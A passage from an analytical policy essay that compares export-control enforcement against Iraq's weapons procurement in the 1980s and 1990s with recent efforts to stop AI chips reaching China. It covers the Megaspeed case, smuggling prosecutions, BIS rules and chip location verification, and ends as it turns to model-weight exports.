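German courts also became stricter, sometimes under existing laws. Eyerle, the manufacturer in Kaufbeuren, had sent some of his missile fuzes to Iraq in pieces. Rietz reports that the court in Augsburg still treated them as weapons of war, because the buyer could assemble them with a screwdriver, pliers and a soldering iron. It sentenced Eyerle to five and a half years, almost twice what H+H's owners received, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the sentence.

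In July 1998 a court in Stuttgart reasoned in much the same way about a man who had supplied Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant. He had exported small tubes for gas centrifuges without bending them into their final shape, and his lawyers argued that unfinished parts were not on the export list. The court ruled that the tubes were covered, since the Pakistanis could bend them by hand. The judgment closed a loophole, but the man had already made several deliveries during the 1990s.

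Payne describes a larger leak. By 1997 Iran had reportedly set up a secret procurement network in Germany and Austria, which bought dual-use goods through front companies in third countries, mainly Austria and Switzerland. One German firm had allegedly agreed to supply gyrocompasses and missile guidance components. These claims come from the magazine *Stern*, and customs officials were still investigating when Payne wrote. If the claims are accurate, Iran could still find willing German suppliers, but it had to hide the goods' destination as well as their use.

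Rietz doubts that any system could stop a careful liar. He points out that an exporter who wants to supply Iran can name Turkey, a NATO member, as the destination and will certainly get his licence. He also says frequent changes in the law created gaps, and that in many cases prosecutors never opened proceedings. By 2002 the licensing office was refusing well under 0.2 per cent of applications, fewer than 50 a year. Rietz takes this as a sign that companies now check before they apply, but a lax office could also refuse that few, so the figure is poor evidence either way.

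We cannot tell from the before-and-after comparison how much the reforms achieved, because other things changed at the same time. Iraq, the customer in most of the known cases, came under a UN embargo in August 1990. The Libyan scandal and the Gulf War made the trade riskier for a company's reputation regardless of the law, and Washington was threatening sanctions. No one knows how many illegal exports went undetected before or after the reforms. The number of investigations more than doubled between 1989 and 1991, but a larger staff can find more offences even when exporters are committing fewer. Payne's 1998 judgment that Europe's record was by then "generally positive" is reasonable, but it can cover only the cases that came to light.

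The comparison does show that a determined member of a voluntary regime can enforce strict rules. Germany unilaterally controlled exports of machine tools, parts usable in rockets, and equipment usable in chemical and biological weapons plants, and accepted that its companies would be at a disadvantage. The German government told parliament that, after the exports that had come to light, it could not wait for wider international rules.

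The timing of Germany's reforms points more to the Libyan scandal than to the MTCR, though the MTCR may have helped. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) notes that some observers credit the regime with encouraging Germany to improve its enforcement laws. American and British officials were already criticising German involvement in the Condor II in autumn 1987, and the Wisconsin Project, an American research group that campaigns against nuclear proliferation, maintains that Bonn ignored hundreds of secret American cables about its exports during the 1980s. The first tightening came a few weeks after Imhausen made headlines. The ten-year penalty followed in July 1990, 13 days before the invasion of Kuwait, so the war cannot explain it.

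Germany's government argued that its own reform could succeed only if all the important exporting countries applied similar standards. It had introduced some of its new rules in a hurry because goods that other countries had failed to stop were about to leave through Frankfurt airport. These included British parts for Iraq's "supergun", a giant cannon, and American goods for a Libyan missile project.

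### American licences for Iraq's weapons sites

An overworked office with no missile experts could plausibly say it had not known what it was approving. The US government had far less excuse, because it had proposed the MTCR, and Ozga describes the regime's original restrictions as virtually identical to existing American ones. Yet between 1985 and August 1990 the Commerce Department approved 771 licences for sensitive exports to Iraq, worth more than $1.5 billion. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* analyses the list of these licences that the department published in March 1991.

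Early in 1988 the Commerce Department licensed the export of $1.4 million worth of precision machine tools and lasers, declared as being for the repair of "jet engines, rocketcases, etc." The buyer was Nassr, the state company for which H+H had needed a cover story about milk separators. The exporter, a German company shipping from the United States, had been in the news months earlier over an alleged attempt to smuggle uranium enrichment blueprints to Pakistan. Commerce consulted the Energy Department but not the State or Defense Departments.

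On 6 November 1986 the Pentagon warned Commerce that intelligence linked Saad 16, a research complex near Mosul, to missile development. In January 1987 Commerce approved $850,000 worth of measuring and test equipment for a "Research and Development Center". Commerce had apparently received an Iraqi letter giving this as another name for Saad 16. In early 1989 the CIA called a special meeting on Iraq for all the agencies concerned with exports. Commerce refused to attend because its "judgment might be contaminated".

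It is harder to say whether the Commerce Department broke the MTCR's guidelines. American procedure required an interagency committee led by the State Department to review exports on the missile list. In May 1987, a month after the regime began, Commerce approved a $60,136 sale to Iraq's Ministry of Defence without any outside review. The goods belonged to a category of compasses, gyroscopes and accelerometers, and the Wisconsin Project says the whole category was on that list. Commerce insisted in 1991 that it had approved no MTCR items for Iraq. The Project's argument relies on category codes. Some of the sales it criticises were to Iraqi Airways, which needed gyroscopes for its aircraft, though the US Treasury later called the airline a front for arms procurement. The MTCR also allowed sales of such Category II items after a case-by-case review, so if the Project has read the codes correctly,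 Commerce's failure was to skip that review.

Ozga cites figures on licence refusals from the General Accounting Office, the auditor of the US Congress. In the regime's first 29 months, the State Department refused 26 missile-related exports and the Commerce Department refused three. All the other members together reported 13 refusals. German firms were supplying Iraq with missile parts throughout this period, so the low number outside the US may not simply mean that few companies applied for licences.

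The Wisconsin Project blamed Commerce's duty to both promote and control exports, and proposed giving the licensing to another department, preferably Defense. Its own evidence suggests that this might not have been enough. The Energy Department approved the machine tools for Nassr, and the State Department approved computers for the same company in mid-1988, although neither department had any duty to promote exports.

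The clearest example of officials acting against their own government's knowledge is a 1990 case described in *Matrix Churchill Group*, from the Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks. In February the State Department warned nine countries that Nassr was looking for glass fibre technology that it might use for missiles and uranium enrichment. In May the Commerce Department was leaning towards refusing a licence for such technology, which Iraq had ordered through an American company that it secretly controlled. Two weeks later, after heavy pressure from the company and the Iraqi government, officials decided that the technology needed no individual licence. They asked the buyer to promise not to send the technical data or products to the Soviet Union, Libya and several other countries. They were still guarding against the Cold War problem of re-export, although the buyer was known as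 a front for Iraq's missile programme.

The government could move quickly once someone outside the licensing office learned of a sale. In 1989 the Commerce Department told a New Jersey company that it needed no licence to sell Iraq a special furnace, supposedly for making artificial limbs. The company had warned that the furnace could aid a nuclear programme. In June 1990 a person outside the government told the Pentagon about the sale, and the White House blocked the shipment.

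### Matrix Churchill and the Scott report

In October 1987, three months after investing in H+H, Iraq secretly bought Matrix Churchill, a machine-tool maker in Coventry. Safa Al Habobi, who had arranged the money for H+H, became chairman. Much like H+H, the company declared civilian uses on its licence applications, equipped Nassr's artillery plants and later supplied the missile programme. By the end of 1992 UN inspectors had found 150 of its machine tools in Iraq and attributed 50 of them to missile work.

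Unlike the BAW, the British government had informants inside the exporter, Matrix Churchill. Two senior managers, Mark Gutteridge and Paul Henderson, gave British intelligence drawings and information about the Iraqi projects. Ministers nevertheless allowed most of the sales. In October 1988, for example, the company applied to export equipment for making long-range artillery rockets. It described the £10 million project as mechanical engineering and the production of metal components, and the government granted the licence.

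The Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks suggest several reasons. Officials wanted to protect their informants and learn more about Iraq's arms industry, and they underestimated how advanced its weapons programmes were. They also feared that British companies would lose business to other European countries. Common guidelines were supposed to remove this fear, but could do so only if each government trusted the others to refuse the same orders.

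British guidelines from 1984 barred defence exports that would significantly help either side prolong the Iran–Iraq war. MEED's *How the UK backed Saddam* recounts that after the ceasefire of August 1988, junior ministers agreed to interpret these guidelines more liberally, allowing exports of machine tools that Britain had previously prohibited. They told neither Parliament nor the customs service. Customs then prosecuted Matrix Churchill's executives for deceiving the licensing officials. The trial collapsed in November 1992, when the defence showed that the government had known what the machines were for and had encouraged the exports.

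The prime minister asked a senior judge, Sir Richard Scott, to investigate. His report of February 1996 was some 2,000 pages long, and both sides in the House of Commons found support in it. According to Hansard (1996), the official record of debates, the trade secretary, Ian Lang, stressed that the junior ministers had approved the licences without seeing the relevant intelligence. He added that Britain had sold Iraq no lethal weapons and that Scott had found no conspiracy. Robin Cook, for the opposition, quoted Scott as saying that the intelligence was "so strong" that insisting on a possible civilian use was equivalent to "the use of a blind eye".

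The dispute mattered greatly to the ministers' careers but makes little difference to the question of enforcement. According to Lang, one part of the government had the facts and failed to pass them to the people signing the licences, while according to Cook, ministers ignored the facts they had. In both versions, Britain had the legal power to refuse the licences and enough information to justify doing so. It is uncertain whether the MTCR covered these machine tools, many of which went to artillery plants, so the case is better evidence of how governments treated Iraq than of how well they complied with the regime.

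The American and British governments had better information than the BAW but made similar decisions, because officials did not want to lose a large customer or did not think it was their job to judge him. More staff and a better database would not have changed that attitude, which weakens the idea that the BAW failed mainly because it was short of staff.

### The French rocket motors

France's offer of rocket motors to Brazil is the best evidence that a voluntary regime can stop a sale. Bowen (1996), in *Brazil's Accession to the MTCR*, explains that Arianespace was bidding to launch two Brazilian satellites and tried to improve its chances by offering Viking engines and the ability to make them. The Wisconsin Project's *The Brazilian Bomb* names four European companies that were to teach Brazil how to make the engines, including MAN in West Germany.

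The United States and France could both cite the 1987 guidelines. The United States considered the technology usable in ballistic missiles, and the guidelines ruled out exporting factories for Category I engines. But they also said the regime was not meant to impede national space programmes, provided these could not contribute to delivering nuclear weapons. When France gave assurances that the use would be civilian, American officials pointed to Brazil's history of deriving military rockets from its space programme.

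Ozga traces the dispute through 1989. The State Department protested in July, and France seemed to give way, but it reconsidered after China approached Brazil. By October President Mitterrand had approved the sale, and an American senator warned that it would make the MTCR "effectively a dead letter". American, British and Canadian officials pressed France to cancel at the members' meeting in London that December. Arianespace eventually withdrew the offer.

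Bowen writes that by the early 1990s the embargo had brought Brazil's launcher to a virtual standstill, with guidance and control systems the main problem. Brazil then adopted export controls, ended a series of ballistic missile projects and joined the MTCR in October 1995. Bowen attributes these changes not only to the embargo but also to Brazil's return to civilian rule, better relations with Argentina and hopes of a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

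Pressure worked on France partly because the other members knew about the sale before any engine had left. Washington could also threaten France with economic sanctions, as it did in October 1989 over a similar proposal to sell rocket engines to India. In 1987 it had blocked American technology for the Italian aerospace company SNIA BPD until Rome dealt with the firm's sales to the Condor II project. These episodes give some support to McGuire's case for American pressure on allies. H+H was too obscure to attract such attention, and its licensing office had recorded nothing for another government to object to.

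France had not yet given the MTCR legal force at home when it made the offer. Ozga reports that the seven founders had agreed in March 1985 to apply the restrictions before the public launch, but Payne dates the French decree to 10 November 1990, about three months after France began running the regime's secretariat. Yet the secretariat's own list of membership dates, which Ozga reprints, gives April 1987 as the date from which all seven founders fully implemented the guidelines, and no other body existed to check such a claim.

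The missing decree probably mattered little to the engine dispute. The French government already had exclusive authority over exports of war material, and it owned or directed much of the arms industry. President Mitterrand could have refused the sale at any time. The delay in issuing the decree mainly shows that members had to do little under the regime beyond promising to comply.

### Would a treaty have done better?

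The weaknesses Ozga saw in the MTCR included its non-binding status, vague guidelines, uneven implementation and the lack of any collective response to a violation. She argued that a sounder regime would need a binding agreement with clear, narrow rules, a procedure for settling disputes and ways to verify that buyers used technology peacefully. Such an agreement would have helped in the dispute over the Viking engines, where both governments claimed to be following the same text. It might also have forced France to legislate sooner.

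A treaty would have done less about the other sales. German law already required a licence for Scud parts, and H+H and Eyerle broke that law. The American and British governments approved exports that they could legally have refused. A treaty could have made those approvals a breach of international law, but other governments would have had to learn of them first. The US Commerce Department kept its licensing decisions secret until after the Gulf War, and British ministers did not even tell their own customs service that they had relaxed the policy. To catch such decisions, a treaty would have had to let outsiders examine members' licensing files, which is a much greater demand than binding rules alone.

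Ozga recognised that members might reject even a modest treaty. Some saw strict controls as an obstacle to their high-technology exports. If negotiators accepted lenient rules to get these members to sign, the treaty could legitimise dangerous sales to nominally civilian space programmes. A voluntary regime at least allowed Germany to impose stricter controls than its partners.

Iraq ran a secret nuclear programme while it was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is a reason to doubt that binding promises help. In 1981 it chose an old method of enriching uranium called electromagnetic isotope separation. Magnets bend a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms curve more tightly, so collectors can catch them separately. exportcontrols.info reports that export controls influenced the choice, because Iraqi officials had noticed that no supplier's nuclear control list included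 the main equipment and software for this method.

By 1991 Iraq had bought machine tools, large presses, furnaces, electrical gear and chemical equipment for the project. Neither the suppliers nor Western intelligence agencies realised what it was all for. The project's full extent became clear only after Resolution 687 gave inspectors unusual powers that April.

Any agreement that works through lists, binding or not, has a gap when a buyer picks a technology that nobody has listed. Iraq's case does not directly test a binding treaty among suppliers, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty bound Iraq as the buyer, while supplier groups wrote the detailed control lists.

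A catch-all control, the usual answer, would have helped in only some of these cases. H+H's owners knew about the weapons use, so Germany's version would have covered their machines and simplified the prosecution, but the owners were already lying about milk separators and might well have lied again. Most of the uranium project's suppliers did not know, because Iraq took care not to tell them. The European Union's version also applies when the authorities inform an exporter that its goods are destined for a weapons programme. That works only if the authorities know and are willing to say so, and in the Matrix Churchill case they knew but said nothing.

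Penalizing governments or companies that break the rules could also discourage governments from sharing information. In 1989, several members of the US Congress wanted sanctions on foreign companies that violated the MTCR. Senator Richard Lugar objected that the partner governments generally spoke openly with Washington about their own companies' missile dealings, and asked whether they would continue if their answers could lead to sanctions. Henry Sokolski, a Pentagon official responsible for non-proliferation, made the same point. Congress passed a sanctions law anyway in November 1990. According to Ozga, the law applied when countries outside the regime traded controlled goods with one another, so it put little pressure on a member that neglected its own exporters. A treaty that did punish members would have to deal with Lugar's objection, since the government whose company committed a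 violation often has the best evidence of it.

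## Can licensing and customs keep track of AI chips?

West German officials and prosecutors had to argue over whether a machine was "specially designed" for making weapons. The United States avoids that argument with AI chips by defining them with a formula that anyone can apply using a data sheet. The American smuggling cases are mostly about who received the chips and where, which a government can check only by tracking the chips after the first sale.

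### How the United States defines a controlled chip

Engineers can store the numbers in an AI model with more or fewer bits (binary digits), and a chip handles short numbers faster than long ones. BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by multiplying the operations it can perform per second, in trillions, by the length of the numbers in bits. Exporters need a licence to send a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China.

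Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The older A100 has a TPP of 4,992, just high enough to need a licence.

The original October 2022 control applied only to chips that could also exchange data with one another very quickly. Nvidia responded by slowing the links on the H100 and selling the result in China as the H800. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the test for link speed. The Chinese company DeepSeek says it acquired A100s and H800s before Washington cut off access to each, according to Fortune (2025). The 2023 rule also covers smaller chips, from a TPP of 1,600, if they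 pack enough performance into each square millimetre. Otherwise a designer could have escaped the control by dividing one large chip into several small ones.

The MTCR's Category I threshold also consists of two numbers, a range of 300 km and a payload of 500 kg, but a missile has to reach both to fall under Category I. A designer can stay below one and exceed the other, as the French did with the Apache. The chip formula multiplies its two numbers, so a designer gains nothing by trading precision for speed. However, a buyer can wire many weaker chips together and train a model on them, though less efficiently, whereas short-range missiles can't be combined to reach a longer range.

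The 2023 rule also required a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever it took delivery. A Singaporean company could still buy the same chips without a licence, so checking a buyer's ownership became as important as checking the chip's specifications.

### How Megaspeed got its chips

Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the Nvidia scandal, began as a subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese games company. Thairath Online reports that five months after the first American chip controls, 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder. In November 2023 that company sold Megaspeed to a Singaporean shell company. McGuire, drawing on *New York Times* reporting, dates the sale to three weeks after Washington extended the controls to Chinese companies worldwide. Four days after the sale, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a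 cloud provider.

At that point Megaspeed had no customers and had never run a data centre. It finished 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. It then secured a large commitment from the Chinese internet company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and bought hardware. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* puts its purchases since 2023 at $4.6 to $4.8 billion, including over 136,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia makes for AI. Suppliers shipped the hardware without a licence because the buyer was formally Singaporean.

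None of this proves that any chips went to China, and until November 2026 Chinese companies could generally rent chips in foreign data centres legally. Megaspeed's critics allege that it was secretly a Chinese company, in which case its suppliers needed licences. They also allege that some of its hardware physically went to China.

The Department of Justice (2026) described the official investigation in a joint statement with the Commerce Department in mid-November. Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. *Trump Admin Threatens Action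 Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron) reports that Singapore had been looking into possible false declarations about server purchases since February 2025.

Nvidia's "no sell" listing did not end Megaspeed's supply of chips. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's finding, from Malaysian trade records, that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. Nvidia replied that its ban had been in force since June 2025, although Commerce had since allowed it to send parts and replacement components. That exception is unlikely to account for 17,544 chips, but other companies could have sold them to Megaspeed.

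McGuire suggests that one such seller was Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Aivres had been one of Megaspeed's main suppliers. Other companies could sell chips to Aivres without a licence because the rules did not prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had later leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

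Some of Nvidia's other statements are hard to reconcile. In November 2025, five months after the ban supposedly began, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked Washington whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told it did not. A year later Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia partner. Nvidia also said in November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. But it had told Washington that it visited eight data centre operators, and two of them said they held no Megaspeed hardware. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia's count to officials of chips sold through its hardware partners was 50,000 too low.

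Accounts also differ on how freely investigators could work. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce investigators, citing a senior Commerce official's consent, and that Commerce then halted its investigation in 2025 and passed it to the Justice Department. Commerce officials replied that no senior official had told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered in the case.

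BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. Investigators sometimes have good reason not to alert a suspect, which might explain the delay. In the listing, BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that diversion had taken place (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026).

### What Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate

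Jensen Huang no longer disputes that smuggling happens. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) quotes him telling the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said this happens after Nvidia has sold its chips to computer manufacturers and those manufacturers have sold finished systems to data centres and cloud companies. When a senator asked about customers who rent computing power, he replied that it was hard to know the end users because they were not his customers.

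In his carefully worded written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed that Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. This covers only Nvidia's own customers and what Nvidia believed about them, so it could be true even if large numbers of chips reached China through a server maker, or if Nvidia asked too few questions. He added that Nvidia was still investigating Megaspeed.

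Nvidia said after the hearing that it had complied with the export laws. A Justice Department official told *Newsweek* the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Megaspeed denies breaking any law. The joint statement in November announced no charges and gave no chip count. Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but McGuire considered his answers evasive.

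Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has a new committee on export controls. More compliance staff should help with direct customers, but would have less effect on a sale by Aivres unless Nvidia required its customers to account for where they sold the hardware.

### Convictions and charges

By mid-November 2026, prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling. The main cases are at different stages, and only the guilty pleas establish what happened.

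| Case | Goods and route | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Houston | H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million, labelled as adapter modules and computer servers | Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty; prosecutors charged two other businessmen |
| Tampa | 400 A100 chips, allegedly sent through Malaysia and Thailand; agents stopped 50 H200s | Prosecutors charged four people |
| Super Micro | Servers worth $2.5 billion, allegedly sold to a company in Southeast Asia, with $510 million worth going on to China | A broker pleaded guilty; the company's co-founder denies the charges |
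| Los Angeles | Servers worth over $300 million, allegedly sent to China through third countries | Prosecutors charged the owner of a technology company in October 2026 |

The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) distinguishes the pleas from the charges in the Houston case. Authorities in that case also seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The department announced the Tampa charges in *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

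Much of the detail on routes and values comes from *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026). Dennis sees the same method in all four cases. A front company buys the hardware, false papers name someone other than the real buyer, and a broker in Southeast Asia forwards the goods. In the Tampa case the front company was Janford Realtor, which dealt in Nvidia chips and had no property listings. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) similarly alleges false paperwork and shipments through third countries.

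The Super Micro case matters most for judging whether governments can rely on well-known companies, because the accused co-founder belonged to a large, established American server maker. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports the broker's plea and the co-founder's denial. In Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026), people familiar with the case said that the intermediary was a key participant in Thailand's national AI programme and that Alibaba was one of several final customers. If they are right, the Thai company would have looked like an ideal buyer to a licensing officer.

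Each violation of the American export control law can bring up to 20 years in prison, compared with the three-year maximum that H+H's owners faced. It is too early to tell whether the heavier penalty deters anyone, as the profits are also far larger.

### How many chips have reached China

Dennis counts about $974 million in the four prosecutions. At the average of roughly $35,000 per GPU that Megaspeed paid, including related hardware, that would be about 28,000 chips. The number actually smuggled could be lower, because the total includes unproven allegations and goods that agents intercepted, or higher, because successful smugglers do not appear in court records.

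Bloomberg compared Malaysian import records with Nvidia's figures and found chips that Nvidia's count had left out. But an import record shows only that hardware entered Malaysia, and it may still be there. If the reported total of 136,000 GPUs is right, Megaspeed could have diverted anywhere from none to all of them.

Researchers can also start with Chinese buyers' purchase records. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang 2026) reports such records for universities under American restrictions. They are better evidence that chips arrived than shipping documents, but they miss buyers who do not publish their purchases, probably including the largest.

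Nvidia's sales by country are a poor guide to where its chips end up. Its revenue from Singapore rose from $2.3 billion to $23.7 billion in two years, which drew attention to the city as a possible transit point. But these figures record where Nvidia bills its customers, and many companies take delivery elsewhere. In 2025, Singapore investigated a suspected fraud involving servers sent to Malaysia. Fortune (2025) reported that minister K. Shanmugam said officials did not know for certain whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia.

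CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The low figure would mean that few chips got past the controls, while the high figure would make smuggling one of China's main sources of advanced chips. Public evidence since then confirms that the trade is large but does not narrow the range much.

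### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security responded to the Southeast Asian routes a week before the Entity List decision took effect. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add other countries. Unless they qualified for an exception, Megaspeed's purchases would now need a licence regardless of who owned the company on paper, so officials would at least have an application to examine.

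The rule also closes most of the rental loophole. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s, which is a small fraction of what Megaspeed reportedly bought.

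An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because BIS counts linked data centres together. A data centre that begins serving Chinese companies after receiving its chips also needs a licence. Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain one. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. This exemption could be difficult to police, because a supplier would find it hard to prove what its customer's chips were computing.

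The licence requirement for the five countries also exempts chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, provided the exporter reports the sales. This lets American cloud companies keep building data centres in places like Malaysia without waiting for licences, but it also gives front companies a reason to pose as American. BIS separately requires a licence for exports to any company with a Chinese parent, which should exclude a firm like Aivres if its ownership is known. Neither provision helps if the owner is hidden, and the rule does not cover domestic sales to Chinese-owned companies.

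Like Germany's catch-all, the new controls depend partly on what the exporter knows. But they also require exporters, foundries and data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, a considerable improvement on the BAW's practice of accepting the applicant's word. Customs officers can do little about rented computing power, since no goods cross a border when a company in Shanghai logs in to a server in Johor. To track such use, BIS would need the operator's accounts and usage records.

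BIS has limited resources for this work. Congress gave it about $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year, and its staff of more than 500 had to cover every kind of dual-use export. Megaspeed's reported purchases cost about 25 times that budget. Extra licensing officers would not have caught those purchases, because the suppliers did not have to apply for licences. More officers would help under the new rule, which brings in applications for five more countries and for data centres worldwide.

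The government may also lack confidence in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a CFR fellow who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". An agency can enforce a rule that others drafted, but BIS may have had little chance to say whether it could manage the work.

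### Where the chip trade differs from the trade with Iraq

The comparison with Iraq is an inference, since none of these accounts of chip smuggling mentions it, but the methods are similar. H+H's papers listed missile parts as milk separators, and Hao Global's listed restricted chips as adapter modules. Iraq secretly owned half of H+H through a trust, and Megaspeed's critics suspect that its Singaporean ownership concealed Chinese control. Exporters of chemical equipment apparently used Austria and France to get around German law, much as chip smugglers use Malaysia and Thailand.

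H+H named its real customer, Nassr, but lied about what the machine was for. A chip smuggler has no need to hide that the chips are for computing, but lies about who will get them. That lie is easier to expose, because an inspector can visit the declared data centre and see whether the chips are there.

Supply is also far more concentrated. Iraq had dozens of German suppliers, many of them small and obscure, whereas the controlled chips in these cases came from Nvidia. That one company could keep a nearly complete record of where its chips first went, and it gives each one a serial number. The most valuable chips run in large data centres that need a great deal of electricity. Iraq could hide a machine tool in an ordinary workshop, but a buyer training a leading model with tens of thousands of chips needs a much more conspicuous building.

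This advantage weakens after the first sale. Nvidia sells to server makers, which sell to cloud companies, which rent to customers Nvidia may never have heard of. The 50,000 chips missing from its count suggest that serial numbers help little unless every seller in the chain reports them. Chinese buyers also need less continuing help than Iraq did, since China has plenty of engineers who can run a server.

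Megaspeed's reported imports of GB300s in a single month were worth more than 25 times everything Iraq paid H+H for machines and components. Higher profits attract more smugglers, but shipments this big should also be easier to notice. Bloomberg's journalists found Megaspeed's shipments in trade records that officials could also have obtained.

American officials had noticed Megaspeed by 2024, when most of its suppliers still needed no licence. In that respect the case is more like the American and British sales to Iraq, which part of the government knew a good deal about, than H+H's dealings with a licensing office that knew little. The difference is that in 2024 the law did not allow BIS to refuse the sales just because they were going to Singapore. BIS could have put Megaspeed on the Entity List, as it eventually did.

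### Can a chip report where it is?

An exporter or government could use regular location checks to detect that a chip had moved, without sending anyone to look. The most common proposal relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. No signal can travel faster than 300 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because the signal had to travel there and back.

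A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip was not in Guangzhou, some 2,600 km away, without determining its exact address. A smuggler can delay the response to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer without copying the key or leaving the chip where it is. A slow response does not prove smuggling, since ordinary network congestion can also cause delays. Officials would have to repeat the test and investigate chips that kept failing it or stopped responding.

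Huang said Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence system helps verify the identity and location of chips beyond the company's immediate customers, but he acknowledged that some customers and countries might not accept it. The buyers who most need checking will be the least willing to accept a voluntary check, but their refusal could still be useful if BIS treated it as a reason to deny a licence or inspect a site.

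Huang's remark also implies that no law yet required such checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification for controlled chips and make exporters report suspected diversion. Chips already in use would be harder to cover than new ones.

Location checks would have worked well against the Tampa and Houston schemes, in which chips were bound for China or other restricted places. They would not detect a hidden owner or a remote user. If Megaspeed kept its chips in Malaysia and rented them to Alibaba, the checks would correctly show every chip in Malaysia.

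### What would show whether the controls work

A reconciled list of serial numbers would be the best evidence on physical diversion. McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips went to which data centres. The list would have to follow each chip from Nvidia through the server maker to the place where it runs, and record replacements and resales. The number of chips that no one could locate would measure diversion far better than the prosecutions do.

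Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If they chose 300 from a list of 136,000 and found all of them, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent, or 1,360, were missing. The inspectors must choose the sample themselves and read each identity from the chip itself, since a label is easy to copy. They should also arrive unannounced. The result would cover only chips on the list, so it would be misleading if the list omitted 50,000 chips.

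To track rented computing power, officials would need data centres' usage records and the names of their customers' ultimate owners. They could then compare the computing power rented to Chinese companies with the 12 million TPP threshold.

Prices in China would be a useful check on this. If the controls make advanced chips scarce there, Chinese buyers should be paying far more than buyers in Singapore or the United States. A small difference would suggest that smugglers were meeting most of the demand, but it could also have other causes, such as Washington approving more sales or Chinese companies switching to Huawei's chips. Analysts would need figures on both before concluding that the controls had failed.

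## Can export rules reach model weights?

A model with one trillion parameters (another name for its weights) fills about one terabyte if the developer stores each parameter in 8 bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits per second, an unremarkable speed for a data centre, can move it in about 13 minutes. A good home connection at a tenth of that speed would need a little over two hours. Real transfers run somewhat slower. The file crosses the border without passing a customs post, as hundreds of millions of small, usually encrypted packets among other traffic. H+H, by contrast, had to declare its machines to a customs office, though the officers there had little chance of noticing what was wrong.

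Export law covers the intangible transfer of a file if the file is a controlled item. It is hard to say whether an AI model is a controlled item, and the US government changed its answer several times between January 2025 and November 2026.

### Software, technology or neither

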